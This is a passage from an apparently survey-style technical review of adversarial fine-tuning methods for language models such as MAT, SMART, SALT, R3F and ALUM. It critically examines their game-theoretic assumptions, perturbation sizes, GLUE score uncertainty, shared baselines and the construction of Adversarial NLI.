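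Because the maximum is inside the expectation over $\theta$, the opponent chooses $\nu$ after the model's parameters are drawn and can pick a different perturbation for each $\theta$. Randomising then doesn't help the model, because each $\theta$ has a fixed worst-case loss and the average of these losses over a mixture can't be lower than the lowest one in it. The best strategy is to put all the probability on the $\theta$ with the lowest worst-case loss, which reduces the problem to the pure-strategy game.

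This opponent is like the attacker who sees the defender's draw in the game between L and R. Moving the maximum outside the expectation gives $\min_\mu\max_\nu G(\mu,\nu)$, where the opponent must commit before the draw, so mixing can help.

The derivation that follows uses the second version, in which the model's derivative averages over one $\nu$ shared by all parameters and the opponent's derivative averages over $\mu$. The misplaced maximum is therefore probably a notation error that did not affect the algorithm. However, the game defined by the printed formula gives no advantage to mixed strategies.

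### Replacing samples with their mean

The theory requires the average penalty over many perturbations, but MAT computes the penalty at the average perturbation. These two values can differ greatly. For example, if the penalty is $\delta^2$ and the sampled perturbations are $+1$ and $-1$, the average penalty is 1, but the average perturbation is 0, which has a penalty of 0.

This example is close to MAT's situation. In the quadratic approximation introduced with SMART, the smoothness penalty has the same value for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. The distribution $\nu$ that the theory prescribes is then also symmetric, so its mean is zero, and a model trained with that mean as its perturbation would incur no penalty. The perturbation applied to the model therefore gets weaker as the sampler explores $\nu$ better.

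MAT's samples don't cancel completely because they come from one short run. With little noise, successive samples stay close together on the same side of zero. If they were independent draws from a symmetric distribution, the penalty of a long moving average with $\beta=0.9$ would be only about 5% of the samples' average penalty.

MAT also replaces the sampled parameters with their mean. When the samples are close together, this does little harm, because the loss at their mean is close to their average loss. But samples that close are nearly the same model, so a mixture of them would behave much like a single classifier. When the samples are far apart, their mean can perform badly even if each of them performs well.

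### What the sampler forgets

The exponent in the formula for $\mu_T$ sums over all past rounds, but MAT's sampler follows only the current round's gradient. Mirror-GAN has the same limitation, since the shortcut is meant to avoid storing information from past rounds.

Suppose the attacker in the game with classifiers L and R has moved the negative points to $+1$ in seven rounds and to $-1$ in five, including the last. L's total loss is $7\times\tfrac12+5\times1=8.5$ and R's is $7\times1+5\times\tfrac12=9.5$. Starting from equal weights with a step size of 1, mirror descent gives L a weight of 0.73. A rule that uses only the last round's losses, 1 for L and 1/2 for R, gives L a weight of 0.38 and R the remaining 0.62.

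Earlier rounds still have some influence on the model, because each run of the sampler starts from $\theta_t$, but the sampler's target does not include their losses. If the target summed the losses from all rounds, it would also become sharper each round, since the ordinary loss $L$ alone would appear 1,000 times in the exponent after 1,000 rounds.

The opponent in MAT keeps less information from earlier rounds because it chooses a new starting perturbation each round. Those rounds affect it only through the current parameters. Keeping the full sum would require evaluating each perturbation against every earlier model, and storing 1,000 copies of BERT with 16-bit parameters would take about 220 gigabytes.

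Responding only to the opponent's latest move is closer to alternating best responses than to mirror descent. Balcan and colleagues found that alternating best responses can cycle, and that even two or three gradient steps against a fixed perturbation can reduce accuracy under attack. MAT takes between 5 and 30 steps, although a high $\beta$ undoes most of the resulting change in the parameters. Whether taking this many steps does harm also depends on the size of the perturbations, which are very small in MAT.

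### One parameter vector at the end

The convergence theorem is about the average distribution $\bar\mu_T$. Hsieh and colleagues' full algorithm ends by sampling from this distribution: it picks a past round at random, then draws parameters from that round's distribution. A classifier that followed this procedure would be a mixed strategy.

MAT returns the single vector $\theta_T$, so the deployed model always gives the same answer for the same text, and an attacker faces a pure strategy. Averaging parameter vectors during training does not change this. An average distribution over L and R still contains both classifiers, while averaging their scores gives one classifier that always answers "negative". The convergence theorem does not cover classifiers built by such averaging.

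MAT's scores on GLUE and Adversarial NLI are therefore evidence about a deterministic model and its training method. They cannot show that randomising at inference helps, because MAT does not do this.

### How small the perturbations are

Zhong and colleagues clip each perturbation to a norm of at most 0.00001, but they do not say which norm they use. BERT's embedding values are initialized randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the trained values are of a similar order of magnitude. If the limit applies to each coordinate, it is about 1/2,000 of a typical coordinate's size. If it applies to the length of a word's whole 768-number vector, it is less than 1/50,000 of a typical length. Under either reading, replacing one word with another normally requires a change thousands of times larger than the limit.

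| Method | Limit on the perturbation | How the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.00001 | each coordinate |
| MAT | 0.00001 | norm not stated |
| SALT, German–English translation | 0.3 | total length |

A limit of 0.00001 per coordinate allows a total length of at most 0.0028 for a text of 100 word pieces, about a hundredth of SALT's limit. (SALT's perturbations probably stayed well below their own limit, as its training settings suggest.)

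The tiny radius also weakens the reason for sampling perturbations. With $\lambda=5$ and a curvature of 1,000 in the most damaging direction, the worst perturbation of that text has a weighted penalty $\lambda R$ of about 0.019. One round of mirror descent from a uniform distribution would make it only 2% more likely than no perturbation, since $e^{0.019}\approx1.02$, so the opponent's mixed strategy would be nearly uniform random noise. Keeping the sum over rounds, which MAT drops, would make the opponent selective at this radius. After 1,000 rounds with similar penalties, the worst perturbation would be about 200 million times more likely than none.

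The noise level is another difficulty. With $\epsilon=1$ and the smallest step size Zhong and colleagues tried, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0045 to every coordinate, about 450 times the limit on the perturbation. If that limit applies per coordinate, clipping would reduce the perturbation to little more than random signs. The same noise in the model's parameters would be nearly a quarter of the standard deviation of BERT's initial weights, and it would accumulate over the steps. A run that trains a useful model almost certainly has far less noise, and step 5 is then mostly ordinary optimisation.

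### FRAT keeps a mixture of models

In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose FRAT (Fully Randomized Adversarial Training), a method for image classifiers that does keep a mixed strategy. FRAT maintains several networks, each with its own parameters and a probability of being chosen. They note that Hsieh and colleagues' algorithm applies to unconstrained strategy spaces, whereas an attacker limited to a perturbation radius has a constrained one.

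In each round, FRAT updates every network by gradient descent on its loss on perturbed images. It also multiplies each network's probability by $e^{-\eta'\times\text{loss}}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which is the mirror-descent step from the table above. The attacker samples perturbations with a Langevin method that projects each one back within the radius after every step. The target density is highest where the loss, averaged over past mixtures, is highest.

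Xie and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They attacked each network with two gradient methods and counted an answer as robust only if it stayed correct under both. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered images, followed by that under attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, one network | 80.6 / 47.6 | 54.1 / 23.2 |
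| Meunier and colleagues' method, four networks | 79.2 / 47.3 | 54.2 / 24.2 |
| FRAT, two networks | 81.1 / 48.5 | 54.6 / 23.9 |
| FRAT, four networks | 81.6 / 49.4 | 55.6 / 25.5 |

FRAT with four networks scored about two points higher under attack than standard adversarial training on both datasets. Meunier and colleagues' mixture also had four networks but did worse, so the number of networks alone does not explain the gain. A training step on CIFAR-10 took 3.19 seconds with four networks, compared with 0.72 seconds for standard adversarial training. The baselines do not include a deterministic vote among FRAT's four networks, so the results do not show whether drawing one at random is better than combining them.

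FRAT also has a convergence proof, but it is for an idealised version that runs in continuous time with a full distribution over parameters. The error bound contains the term $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(U+G)^2T$, where $\gamma$ is the speed at which gradients move the parameters, $T$ is the running time, and $U$ and $G$ are bounds on the loss and its slope. To make the error shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$, Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ in proportion to $1/T^2$. The total distance the parameters can move then also shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, so nearly all the convergence comes from changing the probabilities of models that were present at the start. This works in the proof because a continuous starting distribution already contains good models. The experiments start with four random networks, which almost certainly include no good ones, so FRAT has to find them by gradient descent, which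 the proof does not cover. The attacker in the image experiments also responds only to the current mixture, because Xie and colleagues found that a memory of one round already worked well.

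## Experiments on GLUE: accuracy on ordinary text

GLUE is the usual test of whether adversarial fine-tuning improves accuracy on ordinary text. The published averages rise with each new method, from 81.5 for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base to 85.1 for MAT. There is good evidence of some gain over ordinary fine-tuning, though the size of the gain depends on how carefully researchers trained the baseline. The differences between adversarial methods are mostly too small to rank them, and two methods without an adversary score about as well as the adversarial ones.

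### The nine tasks and the average score

In *GLUE* (2018), Wang, Singh and colleagues combined nine existing English datasets into one benchmark. Most comparisons of adversarial fine-tuning use these eight:

| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Development examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,551 | 1,043 | Matthews correlation |
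| SST-2 | whether a film-review sentence is positive | 67,349 | 872 | accuracy |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,668 | 408 | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | whether two Quora questions mean the same | 363,846 | 40,430 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are | 5,749 | 1,500 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| MNLI | whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or neither | 392,702 | 19,647 | accuracy |
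| QNLI | whether a sentence answers a question | 104,743 | 5,463 | accuracy |
| RTE | whether one text entails another | 2,490 | 277 | accuracy |

The Matthews correlation is 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect answers, and papers report it multiplied by 100. F1 combines the share of predicted paraphrases that are real with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds. MNLI has two accuracies, one for the genres in the training data and one for other genres.

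The ninth task, WNLI, tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to. Its development set shares sentences with the training set but gives them different labels, so a model that memorises its training data gets them wrong. Researchers usually leave WNLI out of development averages.

The overall score averages the metrics within each task and then averages the tasks with equal weight. RTE's 277 development examples therefore count as much as QQP's 40,430. One extra correct answer on RTE raises the eight-task average by 0.045 points, and MAT leads SALT by only 0.6 points.

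The labels for GLUE's development sets are public, so anyone can score a model on them as often as they like. For a test score, researchers upload their model's answers to the GLUE website, which grades them. Development and test averages can't be compared directly, partly because QQP's test set has a different mix of labels from its training set. Ordinary BERT-base, for example, has an F1 of 88.3 on QQP's development set and 71.2 on its test set.

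### Reported scores

These are the development averages over eight tasks. RoBERTa-large has about 356 million parameters, roughly three times as many as BERT-base.

| Training method | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5 | 88.9 |
| FreeLB | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| SMART | 83.8 | 90.1 |
| SALT | 84.5 | – |
| MAT | 85.1 | 90.4 |

The FreeLB score for BERT-base comes from a reimplementation by Zuo and colleagues, and the MAT scores from Zhong and colleagues. On BERT-base, MAT gains 11.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning on RTE and 7.9 on CoLA, which together make up two thirds of its total gain across the eight tasks. This fits the idea that the perturbations curb overfitting, since RTE has the fewest training examples. On QQP, which has 364,000 examples, the gain is under one point.

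SALT also has test-server results for BERT-base:

| Training method | RTE | CoLA | MNLI | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.4 | 52.1 | 84.6 / 83.4 | 80.0 |
| FreeLB | 70.1 | 54.5 | 85.7 / 84.6 | 81.2 |
| SALT | 72.2 | 55.6 | 85.8 / 84.8 | 82.0 |

SALT's gain over ordinary fine-tuning is 3.0 points on the development sets but 2.0 on the test sets. On RTE it shrinks from 9.4 to 5.8, and on CoLA from 6.3 to 3.5. Part of the difference may come from using different baselines, because the test score for ordinary BERT comes from its original developers, whose RTE model did better than the one in the development comparison. Overfitting to the development sets probably also contributes, since researchers choose settings that score well on them.

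The server results are still the best evidence in this section that adversarial fine-tuning helps. MNLI has almost 20,000 test examples, and both FreeLB and SALT beat ordinary fine-tuning on it by more than a point, several times the difference that chance would explain. FreeLB and SALT score almost the same on that task.

With RoBERTa-large, the gain on the GLUE server is much smaller. Zhu and colleagues submitted an ensemble of seven FreeLB models per task, which scored 88.8 over all nine tasks, compared with 88.5 for RoBERTa. Zhong and colleagues report only development-set scores for MAT on GLUE.

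### How precise the scores are

A development set is a sample, and a different sample of the same kind of text would give a somewhat different score. For an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ examples, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. MAT's 74.7% on RTE thus has a standard error of 2.6 points. Its lead over SALT there is 1.8 points, or five examples. The other accuracy scores for BERT-base look similar:

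| Task | MAT's lead over SALT, in points | In examples | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 1.8 | 5 | 2.6 |
| MRPC | 0.6 | 2 or 3 | 1.5 |
| SST-2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| QNLI | 0.4 | about 22 | 0.4 |
| MNLI | 0.15 | about 30 | 0.25 |
| QQP | 0.1 | about 40 | 0.14 |

This is a little too harsh, because both models answer the same questions and a hard sample would hurt both. A fairer test counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. In the best case for MAT, there are only five such questions on RTE and MAT gets them all right. Two equally good models would split 5–0 in one direction or the other one time in 16. Two separately trained models probably disagree on more than five questions. If they disagree on 25 and MAT is right on 15 of them, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 42% of the time.

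CoLA's correlation is about as uncertain as RTE's accuracy. Combining the uncertainty from all eight tasks gives a standard error of about 0.5 points for one BERT-base average. MAT's lead of 0.6 points over SALT and SALT's lead of 0.7 over SMART are close to that standard error, while MAT's lead of 3.6 over ordinary fine-tuning is much larger.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined the statistical power of experiments like these, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. They concluded that the test sets of several GLUE tasks are too small for most attempted comparisons with the best existing models. The development sets of RTE and MRPC are several times smaller than the test sets.

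MAT beats SALT on all eight tasks. If the two were equally good and the tasks independent, the chance of this would be only 1 in 256, so even small leads could together be good evidence that MAT is better. But this assumes that good settings were equally likely to be found for both methods, and there is reason to doubt this.

MAT also works less well for RoBERTa-large, where its average lead over SMART is 0.26 points. MAT is 2.15 points ahead on MRPC (averaging accuracy and F1) and 1.4 behind on RTE, and the two methods score nearly the same on the other six tasks. Without MRPC, SMART's average would be very slightly higher. SMART's published MRPC accuracy of 89.2% is lower than the 90.9% for ordinary fine-tuning, so it may reflect a bad run.

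### Seeds, tuning and copied baselines

Fine-tuning the same model twice gives different results, because the new top layer starts from random values and the training examples arrive in random order. Zhu and colleagues repeated their RoBERTa-large runs with five random seeds. On RTE, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2 for FreeLB. On MNLI, it was only 0.1 for FreeLB. One of the five runs of standard adversarial training on STS-B failed to converge.

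FreeLB's median score on CoLA was 71.1, compared with 67.6 for Zhu and colleagues' own runs of ordinary fine-tuning. Each method was run five times, with standard deviations of around one point, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the gap.

Zhong and colleagues also ran MAT on BERT-base with five seeds and show the spread in a box plot. They report that both the median and the maximum beat the other methods. However, they compare this spread with single published scores, which don't show how much the other methods vary. Their comparison for RoBERTa-large also mixes medians of five runs for FreeLB with the best of ten runs for R3F, a method that uses random noise.

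Tuning makes small leads even harder to interpret. For MAT, the ranges that Zhong and colleagues searched contain 450 combinations of settings, not counting batch sizes or samplers. They presumably tried only some of these, but they appear to have chosen the best settings using the same data on which they report scores. In their ablations, which vary one setting at a time, the best scores on CoLA, SST-2 and MRPC exactly match those in their main results.

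Picking the best of several runs raises the score even if every setting is equally good. The best of ten such runs should beat their average by about 1.5 standard deviations. If RTE scores for BERT-base have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as they did for FreeLB on the larger model, the gain is 1.8 points, equal to MAT's entire lead over SALT. Researchers probably tuned the competing methods on the development sets too, so the bias affects all the scores. It favours whichever method had the longest search, and scoring on a hidden test set would remove most of it.

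The baseline matters even more for the claim that adversarial training helps at all. The SMART, SALT and MAT papers all measure their gains against the same scores for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT-base. The SALT paper describes its scores as a reimplementation, but all twelve are identical to those that the MAT paper copied from the SMART paper. Everyone who worked on SMART also worked on SALT, so they may have reused the same runs.

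The shared baseline's scores look low. In *R-Drop* (2021), a study of a different fine-tuning method, ordinary BERT-base scored 62.3 on CoLA and 68.2 on RTE, compared with 54.7 and 63.5 in the shared baseline. MAT's CoLA score of 62.6 is 7.9 points above the shared baseline and 0.3 above the one in *R-Drop*. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, or one may have searched longer for good training settings. Measured against the *R-Drop* baseline, with one metric per task, MAT's average gain would be about 2.2 points instead of 3.8.

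### R3F: random noise instead of an adversary

Every method above spends computation on finding a harmful direction. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, tested whether this is necessary. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's smoothness penalty but replaces the search with random noise:

1. Run the network on a text's embeddings $x$.
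2. Draw noise $z$ and run the network again on $x+z$. Each coordinate of $z$ comes either from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ or from a uniform distribution between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$.
3. Measure how far apart the two outputs are with the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence $\ell_s$.
4. Update the parameters to reduce the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times this divergence.

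The objective is

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_s\big(f(x;\theta),\,f(x+z;\theta)\big).$$

Aghajanyan and colleagues set $\sigma$ to $10^{-5}$, the same size as the noise that starts SMART's search. R3F is therefore roughly SMART without the ascent step or the proximal term. By their count, one update takes the equivalent of four forward passes, compared with three for ordinary fine-tuning and six for SMART with one ascent step.

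They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large ten times per method with the best settings they had found. They also included a stronger version of ordinary fine-tuning, which trains for longer and uses a corrected form of the Adam optimiser. The table gives the median scores, which are accuracies for every task except CoLA. The last column gives a simple mean.

| Method | MNLI | QQP | RTE | QNLI | MRPC | CoLA | SST-2 | Mean |
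|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 91.9 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 84.4 | 66.2 | 96.4 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary, improved | 90.8 | 92.1 | 87.4 | 92.5 | 89.1 | 68.4 | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| SMART | 90.9 | 91.7 | 89.5 | 94.8 | 83.9 | 69.4 | 96.6 | 88.1 |
| R3F | 91.1 | 92.1 | 88.4 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 70.6 | 96.2 | 89.2 |
| R4F | 90.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 90.1 | 70.1 | 96.8 | 88.8 |

R4F is a variant of R3F that also rescales the top layer's weights so that the layer cannot magnify differences between its inputs. Aghajanyan and colleagues found no clear rule for when to prefer R4F to R3F.

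Longer training and a corrected optimiser raised the mean by 1.3 points, and R3F added a further 1.1. Comparing a method only with the first row therefore credits the method with gains that ordinary fine-tuning could also achieve.

R3F's mean is also 1.1 points above SMART's, but nearly all of this comes from MRPC, where SMART's median was below that of ordinary fine-tuning. On the other six tasks, the means are 88.9 for R3F and 88.8 for SMART. R3F is above FreeLB's published medians on three of the seven tasks, below them on four, and about 0.1 points lower on average. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) uses R3F as its only baseline of the three and cites it as having outperformed both FreeLB and SMART, though "matched" would describe the medians better.

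Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute the gains to reducing "representational collapse", the loss during fine-tuning of general information that the model learned in pretraining. To measure this loss, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze the network and trained only a new linear layer for each of six other tasks. R3F or R4F did best on every task, SMART came next, and ordinary fine-tuning did worst. So R3F and R4F, which use noise instead of an adversary, preserved more information that was useful for other tasks.

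### Dropout may explain R3F's gains

Noise this small seems unlikely to have any effect. On a task with two labels, a tiny perturbation changes the model's output only through its component along one direction in embedding space. Random noise spreads evenly over all the embedding coordinates, and a text of 100 word pieces has 102,400 of them in RoBERTa-large. Its average penalty is therefore about 1/100,000 of the penalty from the worst perturbation of the same length. With a curvature of 1,000, the value used earlier to illustrate MAT's perturbations, R3F's noise would produce a penalty of 0.00000005. Even multiplied by 5, the largest weight that Aghajanyan and colleagues tried, this would be negligible next to the ordinary loss.

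A likelier explanation is dropout, which was on at a rate of 0.1 in these experiments. If the network drops different units in its two passes, the outputs differ even without noise in the embeddings, and by far more than the noise could cause. The penalty then mainly trains the model to give the same answer whichever units are dropped. A run with $\sigma=0$ would test this explanation directly, but Aghajanyan and colleagues kept $\sigma$ at $10^{-5}$ throughout.

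*R-Drop* comes close to being that run. It passes each unaltered text through the network twice with different dropout and penalises the divergence between the two outputs. On BERT-base, this raised the average from 82.9 to 84.1. With the same scoring of one metric per task, SMART averages 83.7 and SALT 84.5. On RoBERTa-large, R-Drop raised the average from 88.9 to 89.7, compared with 89.8 for FreeLB, 90.1 for SMART and 90.4 for MAT. These scores come from different papers, so the problems of baselines and tuning described above apply, but R-Drop, which uses no perturbation, is within a point or so of the adversarial methods.

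The same is true of translation. On the German–English dataset where SALT raised the BLEU score from 34.7 to 36.8, *R-Drop* reports a rise from 34.6 to 37.3.

SMART's ablation on BERT-base suggests that the smoothness penalty matters more on MNLI than on RTE. With only the proximal term left, RTE accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 71.2% for the full method and 63.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, so almost all of the gain on the smallest task remained without an adversary. On MNLI, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 84.8%, close to the 84.5% of ordinary fine-tuning. Dropout could again be responsible for some of the penalty's effect there.

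The direction of a perturbation can still matter. In the film-review experiments of Miyato and colleagues, adversarial perturbations helped far more than random ones of comparable size. FreeLB's perturbations are much larger than SMART's. On GLUE, FreeLB's limits on total length range from 0.15 to 0.6, while SMART's limit allows about 0.003 for a text of 100 word pieces. R3F is therefore a good control for SMART and MAT, which work at the same tiny scale, but it provides little evidence about FreeLB.

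### MAT's ablations

Zhong and colleagues varied two of MAT's settings on BERT-base and kept the others constant. One is $K$, the number of steps that the sampler takes for each player in a round:

| $K$ | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 61.5 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MRPC accuracy | 85.7 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 86.3 |

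They suggest that a small $K$ gives too few samples to approximate the players' distributions, and that a large $K$ makes the running average depend too much on the latest samples. The CoLA scores don't fit this explanation well, since they dip at $K = 20$ and recover at $K = 30$. All six scores lie within a range of 1.2 points, about half a standard error for that task.

Changing $K$ also changes how far the model's parameters move. If the gradient stays roughly constant during a round, raising $K$ from one step to ten multiplies this movement by 11 when the averaging weight $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 41 when it is 0.9. The experiment therefore varies the effective learning rate along with the number of samples, and one would expect a peak in the middle even if only the learning rate changed.

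With $K=1$, each player has a single sample, which is hardly a distribution, yet the CoLA score of 61.5 is already above SALT's 61.0. On MRPC, the same setting scores 85.7%, below SMART's 87.7%.

The other setting is $\lambda$, the weight of the smoothness penalty:

| $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.8 | 60.1 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 | 57.8 |
| SST-2 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
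| MRPC accuracy | 86.5 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 | 85.5 |

A weight of 50 clearly hurts performance on CoLA. A weight of 0.1 makes the penalty 30 to 50 times weaker than the best settings do, yet the model keeps 6.1 points of its 7.9-point advantage over the shared baseline on CoLA, 0.8 of 0.9 on SST-2 and 2.4 of 4.9 on MRPC. Zhong and colleagues infer from these results that adversarial training improves generalisation. On CoLA and SST-2, however, most of the improvement seems to have come from something else, such as parameter averaging, the extra updates, tuning or a weak baseline.

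Three further experiments would help separate these possibilities. Setting $\lambda$ to zero while keeping the running averages would show the effect of weight averaging alone. Giving ordinary fine-tuning and SMART as much computation as MAT would show the effect of the extra updates. Setting the sampler's noise to zero would test the mixed-strategy idea, because without noise MAT does not sample from a distribution. If the score stayed the same, randomisation could not be the reason for it.

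Liu and colleagues compared adversarial and ordinary pretraining with about the same amount of computation. They pretrained one BERT model for a million steps, another for 1.6 million, and a third for a million steps with adversarial perturbations in the second half, which took about as long as the second model. After the same ordinary fine-tuning, average accuracy on the two parts of MNLI was 84.5%, 84.9% and 86.0%. Extra computation accounts for 0.4 points of the 1.5-point gain, and the remaining 1.1 points are about four standard errors on a set of that size. This is better evidence for the perturbations than any of MAT's GLUE scores, though it concerns pretraining.

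### GLUE and newer models

GLUE no longer separates the strongest models. RoBERTa's test score of 88.5 in September 2019 was already above the human score of 87.1 that Zhu and colleagues list. In 2026, GLUE is useful mainly for comparing ways of fine-tuning the same small model, and when the differences are under a point, even that requires a hidden test set or many random seeds.

The gains have also tended to be smaller for better pretrained models. On the development sets, FreeLB added 1.8 points to BERT-base, 0.9 to RoBERTa-large and 0.6 to ALBERT, a later model that scored 90.0 without it. The share of the remaining error that FreeLB removed also fell, from about 10% to 8% to 6%, so the smaller room for improvement does not fully explain the smaller gains.

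All of these experiments use models from 2018 and 2019 and update every parameter during fine-tuning. Many people now fine-tune much larger models by training only a small set of added weights. Training so few weights may limit overfitting, which would leave less for a smoothness penalty to correct. A useful repeat of the GLUE experiments would compare the adversarial methods with R3F, R-Drop and well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning, using the same search budget for each.

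## Experiments on Adversarial NLI: accuracy on hard cases written by people

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is a set of language problems that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa models. The papers on SMART, SALT and MAT all use it to test robustness. Adversarial methods raise the score by about two to three points for RoBERTa-large, though some papers report much larger gains because they used the wrong baseline. The problems don't adapt to the model being tested, so a higher score means the model answers hard questions better, but it is weak evidence of how the model would cope with an opponent who does adapt.

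### How people wrote the problems

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and assigns one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, "contradiction" means that it is definitely incorrect, and "neutral" means neither. In one ANLI example, the premise states that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, whereas ranged weapons act at a distance. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The correct label is contradiction, but the target model predicted entailment, perhaps because the hypothesis repeats many of the premise's words.

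Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected such problems in three rounds. Each round worked like this:

1. A paid writer received a premise and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit them.
2. The current model classified the pair, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label.
3. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
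4. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement.
5. After the round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and used it as the next target.

| Round | Model under attack | Training data of that model | Training examples collected | Test examples | Hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
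| 1 | BERT-large | SNLI, MNLI | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| 2 | several RoBERTa models | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% |
| 3 | several RoBERTa models | the same plus round 2 | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% |

SNLI is an older NLI collection based on image captions, and FEVER pairs claims with evidence. The premises in rounds 1 and 2 came from Wikipedia, while round 3 added news, fiction, transcribed speech and instructions. In each round, the development and test sets are the same size and contain only verified examples that the model misclassified. The training sets also include hypotheses that the model classified correctly.

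### Scores after ordinary fine-tuning

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The labels are balanced, so guessing scores 33.3%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT-large | plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT-large | plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
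| RoBERTa-large | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| XLNet-large | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, all rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

The zero in the first row is guaranteed because round 1 consists of problems that this model got wrong. *InfoBERT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) calls ANLI a strong adversarial dataset that can easily reduce BERT-large to 0%, but this is true only of the model that the people writing the problems were attacking. RoBERTa falls below chance on rounds 2 and 3 because the writers in those rounds were attacking other RoBERTa models.

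Training on ANLI's own examples raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the whole test set from 31% to about 55%, a far larger gain than any perturbation method has produced. The amount of data does not explain this gain. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of an SNLI and MNLI training sample with the same number of ANLI examples, accuracy on the round 2 development set rose from 26.1% to 42.9%.

Training BERT on one round's adversarial examples barely improved its accuracy on the next round's. Adding the round 1 examples to its training data raised its accuracy on round 2 from 28.9% to 32.6%, which is no better than guessing. Adding round 2 raised its accuracy on round 3 from 29.3% to 33.4%. By round 3, the writers were looking for mistakes that a model trained on the earlier rounds still made.

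### ALUM: perturbations during pretraining

SMART, SALT and MAT perturb embeddings during fine-tuning. ALUM, from Liu and colleagues' work on adversarial pretraining, can also perturb them during pretraining, while the model learns to predict masked words. Its objective is SMART's without the proximal term, and in pretraining the masked word serves as the label. Several words may fit a gap equally well, so the original word is a questionable label to base an attack on. The smoothness penalty avoids this problem because it doesn't use the label. Liu and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 10 in pretraining and 1 in fine-tuning, and used one ascent step and the same tiny radius as SMART.

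They continued pretraining the finished RoBERTa-large model with perturbations for another 100,000 steps on 82 gigabytes of text, which took a week on 32 graphics processors. They then fine-tuned it without perturbations, so its ANLI score reflects only the perturbations used in pretraining. Extra pretraining without perturbations changed RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI and SST-2 by at most 0.1 points, but they do not report that control for ANLI.

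The three BERT-base models from the MNLI comparison were also evaluated on the ANLI test sets. The standard model scored 47.4%, the model with longer ordinary pretraining 47.8%, and ALUM 50.1%. Of the comparisons on ANLI, this one best isolates the effect of the perturbations.

### RoBERTa-large scores and their baselines

The next table compares four models trained on the same NLI data: SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and the three ANLI rounds. The last column shows average accuracy across the ANLI rounds, weighted by their size.

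| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| SMART | 72.4 | 49.8 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| ALUM | 72.3 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 57.0 |
| MAT | 74.7 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 58.3 |

Over ordinary fine-tuning, SMART thus gains 2.1 points, ALUM 2.0 and MAT 3.3. The published gains are larger, for three reasons.

The original ANLI paper gives RoBERTa an overall score of 53.7%, but its scores for the three rounds combine to 55.0%. The other models' overall scores in the same table match their round scores, so 53.7% is probably an error. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) supports the higher figure. It tested the released RoBERTa model and reports a simple average of 56.1% over the three rounds, close to the 55.7% simple average of the originally published scores.

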